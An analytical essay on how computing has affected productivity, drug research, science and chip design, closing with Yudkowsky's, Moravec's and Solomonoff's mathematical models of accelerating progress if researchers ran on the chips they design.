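In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch, known as the Solow paradox, lasted well into the 1990s. Computers grew from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% of US companies' investment in equipment by 1996, while productivity growth stayed low by historical standards, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. The 27% is a "real" share, which counts a better computer as more investment even if it costs the same, so it overstates computers' share of what companies spent on equipment.

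US productivity growth then picked up, with output per hour of work growing by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much of this growth came from computers. They multiply the growth of each input by its share of income, add the results, and attribute the remaining growth to total factor productivity. Computers contribute to growth in two ways. Companies that buy them have more capital per worker, and companies that make them produce more from the same inputs.

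By this method, computers account for about a third of US growth in the late 1990s. The economy grew by about 4.3% a year, and more than 1.4 percentage points of that came from more efficient computer manufacturing and from other companies' investment in hardware and software. These figures come from a study by US government economists, which The Irrelevant Investor's *The End of Moore's Law* (2020) cites via Barron's. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) gives a similar estimate for capital alone. Capital added close to a percentage point to growth after 1995, and information technology contributed more than half of that. Semiconductors account for only part of these contributions, since both estimates include software.

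Growth accounting assumes that each input contributes what companies pay for it, so it can't show whether computers were worth more or less than their price. It also leaves out delays. Thompson cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found that companies' investments in computers paid off well, but only after about five years, as managers learned to use them. A delay like that could explain why US productivity growth rose further for several years even though companies cut technology spending after 2000.

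US productivity growth fell to 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2015. *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2016) reports slowdowns of similar size in 28 of 29 other countries, and 24 of the 29 still show a slowdown without the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. The timing fits the idea that progress depended on serial speed, and so does a breakdown by industry that Thompson cites. Industries that use a lot of information technology contributed the most to US productivity growth until 2005 and then held it back from 2005 to 2010, while the contribution of industries that make the technology fell much less. But the later period includes the financial crisis, and many other things changed in those years.

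Another explanation is that innovation became too concentrated. The US granted 99,000 patents in 1990 and 208,000 in 2010, and computing, communications and electronics accounted for about 87,000 of the 109,000 extra patents, according to *Bottlenecks* (2024). Most industries need inputs from many others, so rapid progress in one field may do little for the whole economy if the others fall behind. For example, a carmaker with excellent electronics still depends on progress in batteries, steel and paint.

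### What a 5% share of costs allows

Suppose a company spends $100, including $5 on computing, and the price of computing falls by 25% a year. That rate is realistic for the past, since *Measuring Moore's Law* puts the average fall in the cost of making a transistor at 20–30% a year.

If the company buys the same amount of computing as before, its total costs fall from $100 to $98.75 in the first year. Even if computing becomes free, they can't fall below $95, so output per dollar can't rise by more than 5.3%, which is the limit Amdahl's law gives when money replaces time.

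A company that keeps spending $5 on computing can buy a third more each year. Growth accounting gives computing a weight equal to its share of costs, so

output = constant × computing^0.05

if everything else stays the same. A doubling of computing then raises output by 3.5%.

| Years | Price of computing | Gain in output per dollar, same amount of computing | Gain in output per dollar, same spending on computing |
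|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% of the original | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 24% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 33% |

After 20 years the second company has 315 times as much computing and produces a third more. Which column is closer to reality depends on whether the company finds new uses for computing. A bakery that uses a computer for its accounts soon runs out of uses, because more computing doesn't make bread bake faster. A bank may keep finding new uses, and the share of its spending that goes to computing may even rise, which would make the gains larger than in the table.

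The same formula shows roughly how much the stall in serial speed could have reduced yearly growth. Preshing estimates that growth in single-thread performance fell from 52% to 20% a year after 2004. With a weight of 5%, and no benefit from extra cores, that would take 1.2 percentage points off yearly growth, most of the actual slowdown of 1.5 points. But a typical company's technology budget also covers software and staff, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast. If processors and the machines around them make up 1% of costs, the loss is only about a quarter of a point, or a sixth of the slowdown. The true figure may be lower because some programs did use the extra cores.

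Thompson's estimate looks high by this standard. He estimates that by 2007, workplaces with one standard deviation more parallelism were about 1.5% more productive. Companies spent about 4% of their revenue on information technology in 2002, according to a market research estimate he cites. With a weight of 4%, a 1.5% gain would take about 45% more computing. But the first dual-core PC chips had come out only two years earlier, and many offices must still have had older machines. Either computing was worth much more to these companies than they paid for it, or something besides cores helped them.

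### Gains that GDP leaves out

Many economists argue that official statistics miss much of what computers do for people. GDP values most things at the price the buyer pays, so it records very little for a free map or search engine, however useful. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Noah Smith (2026) cites research that found large gains for consumers from online shopping and for households from good internet access.

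These gains are real, but they explain the slowdown only if statisticians missed much more after 2004 than before. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.8% a year instead of 1.3%, it would have been about 16% higher after ten years. To account for the slowdown, the missing benefits would have to be worth roughly that much, on top of whatever the statistics already missed in the 1990s. Official price indexes understated how fast computers improved, but by at least as much before 2004 as after. Correcting for this and other likely errors makes the slowdown in output per hour larger.

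Statisticians can also overstate the improvement in a company's computers if they count a chip with twice the peak performance as twice as much computer when the company's software is single-threaded.

### The AI boom in the economy so far

US spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The building boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

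Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations are based on data from calm periods. More importantly, both estimates cover only demand, which rises when firms build data centres and when people feel richer. They leave out anything that the computers then help people produce, so a small effect on GDP today could be followed by a large effect on productivity, or by none.

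US productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% over the four quarters to early 2026, and has risen by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. But in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect still appears small.

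Output per hour can also rise because companies use their workers and machines more intensively. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which removes this effect, grew by just 0.07% over the same four quarters, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. A single year of this measure is not very reliable because it is calculated by subtracting several uncertain estimates.

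Economists disagree about how to read these numbers. Furman thinks AI may account for about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% growth in productivity since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no "AI miracle" and calculates that total factor productivity has fallen in 2026. Both spoke to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

Furman expects larger gains because few companies have learned to use AI well. He estimates that perhaps 10% have made large gains. Most barely use it, and some have become less productive for now because they pay people to work out what to do with it. This lag resembles the five-year delay that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found with earlier computers. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

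### More computing, fewer drugs per dollar

Computing has improved results within several technical fields, such as weather forecasting, but research as a whole can still become less productive. The best-known case is drug discovery. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues counted how many new drugs US regulators approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars that companies spent on research. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Meanwhile, many of the tools of drug research had improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

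Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

- **Old drugs keep getting in the way.** A new drug has to improve on every successful earlier one, and most of those are now cheap. The paper compares this to a music business in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles, and all the Beatles' records are free.
- **Regulators have become more cautious.** Each safety scandal brings stricter rules, and regulators rarely relax them afterwards.
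- **Companies spent too freely.** They added staff and projects in the hope of beating competitors, which raised costs more than output.
- **Companies relied on brute force.** They tested huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, expecting that a molecule that worked on the protein would also work in patients. Often it didn't.

Computing could not fix the first three causes, and it may have worsened the fourth by making mass testing cheap. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a series of tests that each imperfectly predict how a molecule will perform in patients. In their model, raising the correlation between a test and the real outcome by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. Running a poor test faster mostly produces more molecules that fail later, in expensive trials.

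The decline stopped around 2010. US regulators approved 21 new drugs that year, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. A follow-up by Scannell and others, *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), attributes the recovery to better knowledge of the causes of disease, a shift towards rare diseases and more flexible regulators. Computing helped produce some of that knowledge, much of which comes from cheap DNA sequencing. Without computing, the cost of developing a drug might have risen even faster before 2010, so the earlier decline doesn't show that computing was useless.

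A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, makes a broader version of this point. People don't value computing for its own sake, and each doubling of it improves health only through drug research, medical trials and hospitals. Health has therefore improved at a rate closer to the interest on a savings account than to Moore's law.

### Where scientists' saved time goes

AI now speeds up some work that computers could not do before, such as reading papers and proposing hypotheses. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that this barely shortens a project if such tasks take only 5% of its time. His example is Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs, while others make the molecules quickly, check their quality, and test them in cells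 and mice.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 American and British researchers, suggests that many scientists have run into this limit. Respondents believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of this time back into research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or checking results, and about 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

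Checking the AI's work also takes time. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, according to Gamble's (2026) interview with Mihai Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Someone who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of that time checking would have a little over five hours left.

These are scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI tools. Codreanu and colleagues didn't examine how good the untested hypotheses were. If most are poor, the longer backlog does little harm, but it isn't progress either. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could lower the value of the extra work. The survey didn't measure discoveries, so it can't show whether science as a whole has sped up.

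Usage records fit the survey fairly well. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to check or revise the answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employs two of the three researchers and pays the third as a contractor.

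The limit is less severe where scientists can test ideas on a computer. A mathematician can have a program check a proof, and an engineer can simulate a design before building it. Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery most in such fields, though researchers there still need good data and enough computing power for large simulations.

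## Do faster computers speed up the design of faster computers?

Faster computers help engineers design chips, but probably only modestly. Much of the work consists of people tracking down mistakes, and a new manufacturing process takes years of experiments and factory building. Between 2008 and 2012, people interested in AI argued online about the size of the effect, because chip design looked like an existing example of a technology that speeds up its own improvement. They had few facts about how chip companies spend their time, but some are now available from industry surveys.

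### Intel with the wrong computers

Chip engineers use computers, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that using a technology to improve it isn't enough to show that it continually speeds up its own progress. He compared two investors. One buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 of interest every year, so his income rises only once. The other earns 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so his savings grow by 4% a year. The difference becomes clear if each receives an extra $10,000. The first spends it and his later income doesn't change, while the second invests it and his gain keeps compounding.

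Yudkowsky then applied the same test to Intel. He guessed that an 18-month doubling would take about 19 months if its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and about 17 if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology. He thought computing power was not what held the engineers back, and that Intel probably spent much less on it than on salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

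Yudkowsky's guess of 19 months with old computers depends on more assumptions than his guess of 17 months with faster ones. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years. Suppose that engineers wait for their computers for one month in every 18. Computers 100 times as fast would cut the 18 months to about 17. But computers a hundredth as fast would turn that one month of waiting into 100 and lengthen the cycle to 117 months. To finish in 19 months, Intel would have to run many old computers side by side or use simpler simulations. Yudkowsky expected Intel to use clusters of old chips, which works only if the simulations can be divided among them.

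### A former Intel engineer replies

Jed Harris, who had spent two years in process engineering (the development of manufacturing methods) at Intel, answered in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. He gave two examples from his work.

Engineers find a chip's critical paths, the slow signal routes that limit its clock speed, by simulating the physics of the chip. A better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. When they shrink a design, different paths can become critical, so they have to simulate it again.

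The other example was a tool for watching a working chip through an electron microscope. A colleague of Harris's had written much of its software in Lisp, and used the tool to find the cause of manufacturing faults that nobody else had been able to diagnose. Harris saw this as typical. Engineers make progress by trying out new ways to model and measure chips, and fast computers let them use software that is inefficient but easy to change.

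Yudkowsky asked Harris to put a number on the effect. Harris estimated that the same designers, with the same tolerance for bugs, would finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster if they had computers from ten years in the future. His evidence was that cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

That evidence suggests engineers needed the extra computing power to cope with the extra complexity. It doesn't show that they could finish hundreds of times sooner, because some of the work is thinking, which faster computers don't speed up. If thinking took even one month of an 18-month cycle, faster computers could make the cycle at most 18 times as fast.

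Harris also made a large exception for the development of new manufacturing processes. This takes many physical experiments, and he assumed, as a cautious guess, that more computing power would not speed it up at all. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so on his assumption the sealed computers from 2018 would not have sped up Moore's law in the narrow sense.

The speed of designers' computers would affect how well they used the transistors. Harris expected designers with faster computers to try more radical ideas, such as chips without a central clock or chips that do much more at once. At the time, only about a tenth of a chip's devices changed state in any one cycle. With slower computers, designers would have left more margin for timing errors and probably turned to multiple cores sooner.

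Yudkowsky used "Moore's law" for all the exponential trends in computing, so he and Harris were partly answering different questions. Harris's answer still matters if it is right, because design contributed about as much as manufacturing to past growth in processor speed.

### The argument from the stall

In a later discussion, a programmer who worked on chip-design software said its running time was a major bottleneck in designing the next generation of computers. Critics replied that this idea had already failed a test when clock speeds stalled.

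Their argument starts from the kind of computing that chip design needs. If the simulations are serial, a company can't speed them up by buying more computers. It can only get the fastest processor on sale and keep it running, so each generation of chips has to wait for the previous one. This would explain why progress was exponential. But when clock speeds levelled off, simulations of ever more complex chips should have taken ever longer, and growth in transistor density should have stalled too, yet density kept growing.

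If the simulations can be divided among many processors, a rich company could get ahead of Moore's law by buying more processors. It could even keep 30% of the chips it made, build supercomputers from them, and use those to overtake its competitors in chip design. No company was known to be doing this.

One could combine the two cases by supposing that simulations were serial at first and became parallel later. Parallel software would then have had to improve just fast enough to replace the lost growth in clock speed, because otherwise Moore's law would have faltered or sped up. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called this "an implausibly small window".

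Those who saw serial speed as a bottleneck explained the timing by arguing that it became a serious limit only after it stopped growing. Before the stall, a design team could wait for the next processor, which would run its old software faster. Rewriting the software for many processors was expensive, and Harris pointed out that few people could do it well. Once serial speed stalled, the companies that wrote simulators had a reason to pay for the rewriting.

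They also argued that Moore's law is a shared business plan. Chip companies plan their products years ahead, following the same roadmap as their suppliers and competitors. Each company buys enough computing to keep to the schedule and has little reason to buy more. On this view, the trend is smooth because companies adjust their spending to stay on it.

A simple calculation shows why they might stop there. Suppose that engineers spend 30% of their time waiting for simulations that divide perfectly among processors:

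| Computing power | Time for the same work | Output per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1 |
| 2× | 85% | 1.18 |
| 4× | 77.5% | 1.29 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 1.43 |

The first doubling of computing raises output by 18%, and the next raises it by only 10%, although it costs twice as much. If the price of computing halves every two years, a company that waits two years can get the same improvement for half the money.

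This explains the companies' behaviour well, but accepting it means giving up much of the original claim. If a company could go faster by buying more computers but decides that it isn't worth the money, then its computers don't determine how fast it goes. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that perhaps buyers care about percentage improvements and Intel spends whatever it takes to deliver the usual one.

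### Was density the right thing to measure?

The critics' premise that density growth survived the stall was hard to check when they used it. If a process took five years or more to develop and bring into production, as it does now, engineers had begun work on the processes of 2010 around the time clock speeds stalled. Later processes, such as TSMC's N5, are a better test. N5 entered production in 2020, so its developers had worked almost entirely with computers from after the stall. Yet it fit a given circuit into less than a quarter of the area needed on the 16-nanometre process that Nvidia was using in 2016, so density still doubled roughly every two years.

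Density growth then slowed sharply, about 15 years after clock speeds stalled. A shortage of serial speed would probably have slowed it sooner, and the physical difficulty of shrinking memory cells and gates explains the slowdown more directly. Density therefore kept growing long enough after clock speeds stalled to rule out tight control by the serial speed of engineers' computers.

But it doesn't refute Harris, whose claim was about chip design. He had assumed that process development would go on at the same pace whatever computers Intel had. Steady growth in density is little evidence about design, because chip designers could have struggled with slow simulations while process engineers went on giving them more transistors.

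There is some evidence that the stall in clock speeds hampered chip simulation. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, reports on an industry survey for Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. He writes that simulators had relied partly on rising clock speeds to improve, and that when these levelled off, simulation could no longer keep up with the growing complexity of chips. The problem was worst for large designs that contain processor cores and the software that runs on them.

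A simulator has to work through a chip's clock cycles in order, as a weather model does with its time steps. If a simulator runs 1,000 cycles of a large design per second, it would take about five weeks to simulate one second of a 3-gigahertz chip's operation, which is three billion cycles. A company can speed up short tests by running thousands of them at once on separate computers, but it can't split up a test that has to start an operating system and then run a program on it.

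Designers got around the problem by loading the design into an emulator, a machine built to imitate other chips, or into FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. The imitated circuits then all run at the same time, as they would in the real chip. At a million cycles per second, the same test would take 50 minutes.

This supports the view that serial speed mattered and that engineers found parallel methods when they had to. One drawback of the switch, Foster notes, is that a very large design has to be split across several FPGAs, which is often a major engineering project. His employer sells emulators, so he has an interest in concluding that ordinary simulation is no longer enough, but his explanation fits what both the critics and their opponents knew about clock speeds.

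### One month of computer time

Waiting for computers could become the largest part of chip design if AI took over the human work, even if it is a small part today. One of the critics gave the example of a year of progress under Moore's law that takes one solid month of computer time and eleven months of human work.

| Change | Human work (months) | Computer time (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
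| None | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Computers 100 times as fast | 11 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Human work 10 times as fast | 1.1 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Human work takes no time | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Computers 100 times as fast would speed up progress by only 9%, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess for the sealed machines. Removing all the human delay would speed it up 12-fold, because only the month of computer time would remain.

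After that, the pace of progress would depend on the computers. If the next generation of chips ran the same simulations twice as fast, the month would shrink to two weeks, and progress would accelerate. But Harris had observed that simulations grow as chips get faster. If each new chip is twice as fast but its successor takes twice as much simulation, the work would still take a month. Progress would then stay at 12 times its earlier rate.

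Twelve-fold is also a generous figure, because the example has no place for physical work. Suppose that three of the eleven "human" months actually go on making sample chips and testing them. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need four months for a year's progress, which is a three-fold speed-up. A larger computing share lowers the ceiling too. If simulations took six months of the year, removing the human work could only double the pace. (What happens when the researchers themselves are software, so that better chips speed up their thinking as well, is a separate case.)

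### How chip designers spend their time

The critic chose one month in twelve for the sake of argument. Surveys of chip designers give a rough idea of the real share, at least for verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what it should.

Verification takes about half the time in a chip project. SemiWiki reports an average of 55% in 2016, and Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports roughly half. Design engineers also spend about half their time on verification. Siemens reports that they spent 46% in 2007 and 50% in 2010, and its *Part 8* (2022) reports 49% in 2022. That share barely changed in 15 years, although computers became far more powerful.

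Part of the reason is that verification can use any amount of computing. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, a circuit with a 128-bit input has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A billion computers, each trying a billion inputs per second, would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Engineers must therefore choose which cases to test, and when computers get faster, they can test more cases instead of finishing sooner. They also use formal methods, which prove that a design has some property for every possible input.

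People do most of the remaining work. According to SemiWiki, verification engineers in 2016 spent nearly 40% of their time debugging, which means finding out why a test failed. They spent 22% writing tests and running simulations, 22% building the software that applies the tests, and 14% planning. Debugging was still their largest task in 2022.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much infinitely fast computers would speed up a project. If verification takes 55% of the project, and only the 22% of verification time spent writing tests and running simulations is waiting for a computer, then waiting takes up 12% of the project. Removing it would make the project 1.14 times as fast. If all the debugging were waiting too, waiting would take up 34% of the project, and removing it would make the project 1.5 times as fast. An 18-month project would take about 16 months in the first case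 and 12 months in the second.

The surveys measure what people do, which can differ from what delays them. A simulation that runs overnight takes up none of an engineer's day but can still delay a decision until the morning. Engineers also wait for software outside verification, such as programs that arrange the circuits on the chip. The true effect could therefore be larger than 1.5-fold, though Harris's factor of hundreds looks unattainable. Both estimates for the project are larger than Yudkowsky's guess of one month in 18, but he was guessing about Moore's law as a whole, including the manufacturing process.

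More computing power has not reduced the need for engineers either. Siemens found that between 2007 and 2022, demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while demand for design engineers grew by 2.7% a year, or about 1.5-fold. The average project now has one verification engineer per designer, and processor projects often have five per designer.

Spending is another clue to how much computing limits chip companies. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC invested $15.7 billion, mostly in factories and their equipment, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were 7.8% of its $40.2 billion revenue, or about $3.1 billion. Its spending on computers for research can only be part of those expenses, plus whatever part of the investment went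 on computers. Yudkowsky was probably right that a company like this spends much less on computing for research than on factories. But TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia designs chips and has no such factories to pay for, so computing could be a much larger part of its costs.

### AI in the design office

If human work takes up most of a chip project, AI could help more than faster simulation does. Chip designers have adopted it quickly. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 survey participants report using AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials. They use it mainly to find the causes of failed tests, write new tests, and analyse which parts of a design the tests cover.

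However, only 9.0% describe AI as broadly integrated into their verification work. The main obstacles are connecting it to existing software, getting good data, and trusting or understanding its answers, rather than cost. The survey also counted machine-learning and optimisation methods older than today's language models as AI, so the 82.8% doesn't show how many teams have changed the way they work.

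Participants most often report higher productivity and faster debugging, but Siemens gives no figure for the hours saved. Based on the 2016 shares, if AI halved debugging time, it would free 20% of a verification engineer's time, and the same engineer could do 1.25 times as much. If verification is 55% of a project, the whole project would go about 1.12 times as fast. AI that also wrote the tests and the test software would help considerably more, unless engineers had to spend the saved time checking its work.

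So far, the results of chip projects have got worse. When the first manufactured version of a chip has a serious fault, engineers have to correct the design and send it to the factory again. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) found that 5% of participants working on chips of this kind reported success at the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most projects were also behind schedule. The 2020 survey found a first-time success rate of 32%, but Siemens has since changed how it recruits participants, so that figure isn't strictly comparable.

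This doesn't mean that AI made things worse, because the chips have become more complicated, with more processor cores, more software, and stricter safety and security requirements. Many of the participants in 2026 worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to verify. Siemens warns against picking out any one cause. Still, if AI had already made verification several times as productive, we would expect fewer failures or much shorter projects. Designers may be using the gains to attempt chips they would not have tried to build before, as they did with faster simulators.

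### Five to seven years for a new node

A better manufacturing process takes much longer to arrive than a better design. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive C. C. Wei said that developing a process such as A14, building the factories and reaching high-volume production "now takes five to seven years", and that there are no shortcuts. SemiWiki quotes him as saying that a new factory alone takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production.

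If those steps follow one another, a process that took no time to develop would still need three to five years to reach customers from a new factory. TSMC can save some of that time by converting old production lines, as it is doing with 5-nanometre equipment to make more 3-nanometre chips. Wei has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, since investors were asking him about new competitors, but his company's schedule for A14 supports his point. Close to 90% of TSMC's test memory chips already worked in July 2026, yet the company planned to start trial production only in 2027 and volume production a year later.

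TSMC can still introduce a new full node about every three years because it works on two or more at once, much as a pipelined processor works on several instructions. This overlap doesn't help an engineer who needs to see how one process performs in production before designing the next.

A sudden improvement in computers or AI would reach chip manufacturing slowly. If TSMC's engineers were given computers from 2036 today, which they could use but not open, chips on sale before the end of the decade would probably be little denser than they would have been otherwise, because the company has already fixed the main features of its A14 process and started preparing for production.

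Chip designers can improve performance without waiting for a new node, though. On a logarithmic scale, better design accounts for about half of the GB300's performance gain over the P100. Faster computers and better AI could therefore speed up much of the progress in AI chips without any change in the factories, as long as designers keep finding better ways to use the transistors they already have.

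## What would happen if the researchers ran on the chips they design?

If chip researchers were programs running on the chips they designed, every faster chip would speed up work on the next one. In the simplest model, computer speed, which would otherwise double every 18 months, would double at ever shorter intervals and become infinite within three years. That result requires everything to speed up, including experiments and factories. If making a chip always takes some minimum time, speed never becomes infinite, but it can still grow far faster than under Moore's law.

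### Eighteen months, then nine

Yudkowsky expected better computers to help Intel's engineers only a little, partly because the engineers would still think at human speed. Later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines the engineers as uploads (software copies of human minds) running on the chips their factories make.

Suppose that computer speed doubles after every 18 months of research, as the researchers experience time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The researchers then think twice as fast and get through the next 18 months of work in nine. The doubling after that takes four and a half, and so on:

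18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The sum never passes 36 months because each term is half of the time remaining. After ten doublings, the researchers think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, about one day of the 36 months is left, and the next doubling takes 13 hours.

In a continuous version, the researchers benefit from each small improvement at once. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the time that the researchers have experienced. Speed grows exponentially with research time, so with suitable units it equals e^*y*. Speed is also the rate at which the researchers' own time passes, which gives

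d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

Dividing both sides by e^*y* and integrating gives e^(−*y*) = *C* − *t*, where *C* is a constant. Therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), and speed = 1/(*C* − *t*)

As *t* approaches *C*, speed grows without limit. If speed doubles every 18 months of research time, *C* is about 26 months (18 ÷ ln 2). That is ten months sooner than in the stepwise version, because the researchers speed up continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling.

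Yudkowsky imagined giving the simulated researchers chips from six doublings ahead. Unlike Intel's human engineers, they would then do everything 64 times as fast.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached the same equation nine years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Under these assumptions, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec considered the first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. But speed still becomes infinite at a finite date if it grows only as the square of knowledge. If it grows in direct proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

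Between these two cases there is a narrow range in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. One example, from Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, is

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (1 + ln *x*), with solution *x* = exp(e^*t* − 1)

Squaring the factor in brackets brings the infinity back.

### An older model, based on numbers

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched modern AI research, published a similar model in the 1980s. Later writers sometimes describe it as a speed argument, but it depends on how many AI scientists money can buy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years if AI doubled the effective number of computer scientists. His equations are

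d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*, and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI scientists, and *A* is ln 2 ÷ 4, which gives the four-year halving. More scientists make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys more AI scientists.

If *R* is 1, the first year's spending would, at the starting price, buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would then become infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. The scientists in the model never think faster, so the stall in serial speed doesn't affect it. The model does assume that twice as many scientists make progress twice as fast, which people dispute for reasons unrelated to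 serial speed.

Solomonoff predicted growth of at least 100-fold over the 11 years, not an infinite number of scientists. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. Yudkowsky similarly points out that known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists infinite progress as one meaning of "singularity" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

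Sandberg doesn't think this makes the models useless. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take as a sign that the theories no longer apply there. The speed argument must fail before the eleventh doubling, when the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install new chips in 13 hours. It could still describe the first few doublings fairly well.

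### What has to speed up

Yudkowsky called his scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and listed its assumptions. The most important is that better chips raise the serial speed of the minds that run on them. He knew in 2008 that chip makers were adding cores instead of raising clock speeds. But a brain does many things at once, so a program that imitates one could use extra cores to think faster. This would work until every parallel part of the brain had its own processor. After that, extra cores could only run more researchers.

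Suppose the extra cores didn't help at all, and the researchers sped up only as fast as single processors do. Single-thread performance has recently grown by about 12% a year, which doubles it in roughly six years. The sum would then be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 years. In this model, slow growth in serial speed only postpones the infinity. The infinity would disappear only if serial speed stopped improving or each doubling became much harder than the last.

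Experiments and factories also have to keep up. Yudkowsky assumed that robots and sensors would improve as fast as the chips, and that customers and investors would live at the same speed as the researchers. He admits in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that sensing and handling technologies have tended to improve more slowly than computers. If that continued, the researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for robots to finish experiments.

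He suggests a way to tell which fields have this problem. If a laboratory closes at night so that its staff can sleep, its equipment isn't the bottleneck, and researchers who never slept would speed up its work. Astronomers schedule every minute on an expensive telescope, so doubling their thinking speed would only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". By this test, most laboratories could go faster. Chip factories are more like telescopes, because their machines are so expensive that owners run them day and night.

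Yudkowsky replies that if equipment became the bottleneck, investors would fund faster equipment. That is reasonable, though he accepts that building new equipment takes much longer than rewriting a program.

Finally, the model assumes that chips have not reached any physical limit. An obstacle that took ten more years of research to overcome would delay researchers running at 64 times human speed by only eight weeks. But the speedup applies only to thinking, so a test that physically takes ten years would still take ten years.

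The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the model omits items found in even the simplest standard models of growth. He also pointed out that factors can each encourage the next in a loop without growth speeding up. Yudkowsky agreed that such a loop can get stuck for a very long time if one round produces no improvement. He claimed only that growth would accelerate if research kept producing faster chips as it had in the past.

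### Does Moore's law follow the calendar or the engineers?

Past data can't show whether chips improve with calendar time or with the time engineers spend working. Engineers have always thought at about the same speed, so 18 months on the calendar have also been 18 months of an engineer's working life. The difference would matter only if engineers thought faster.

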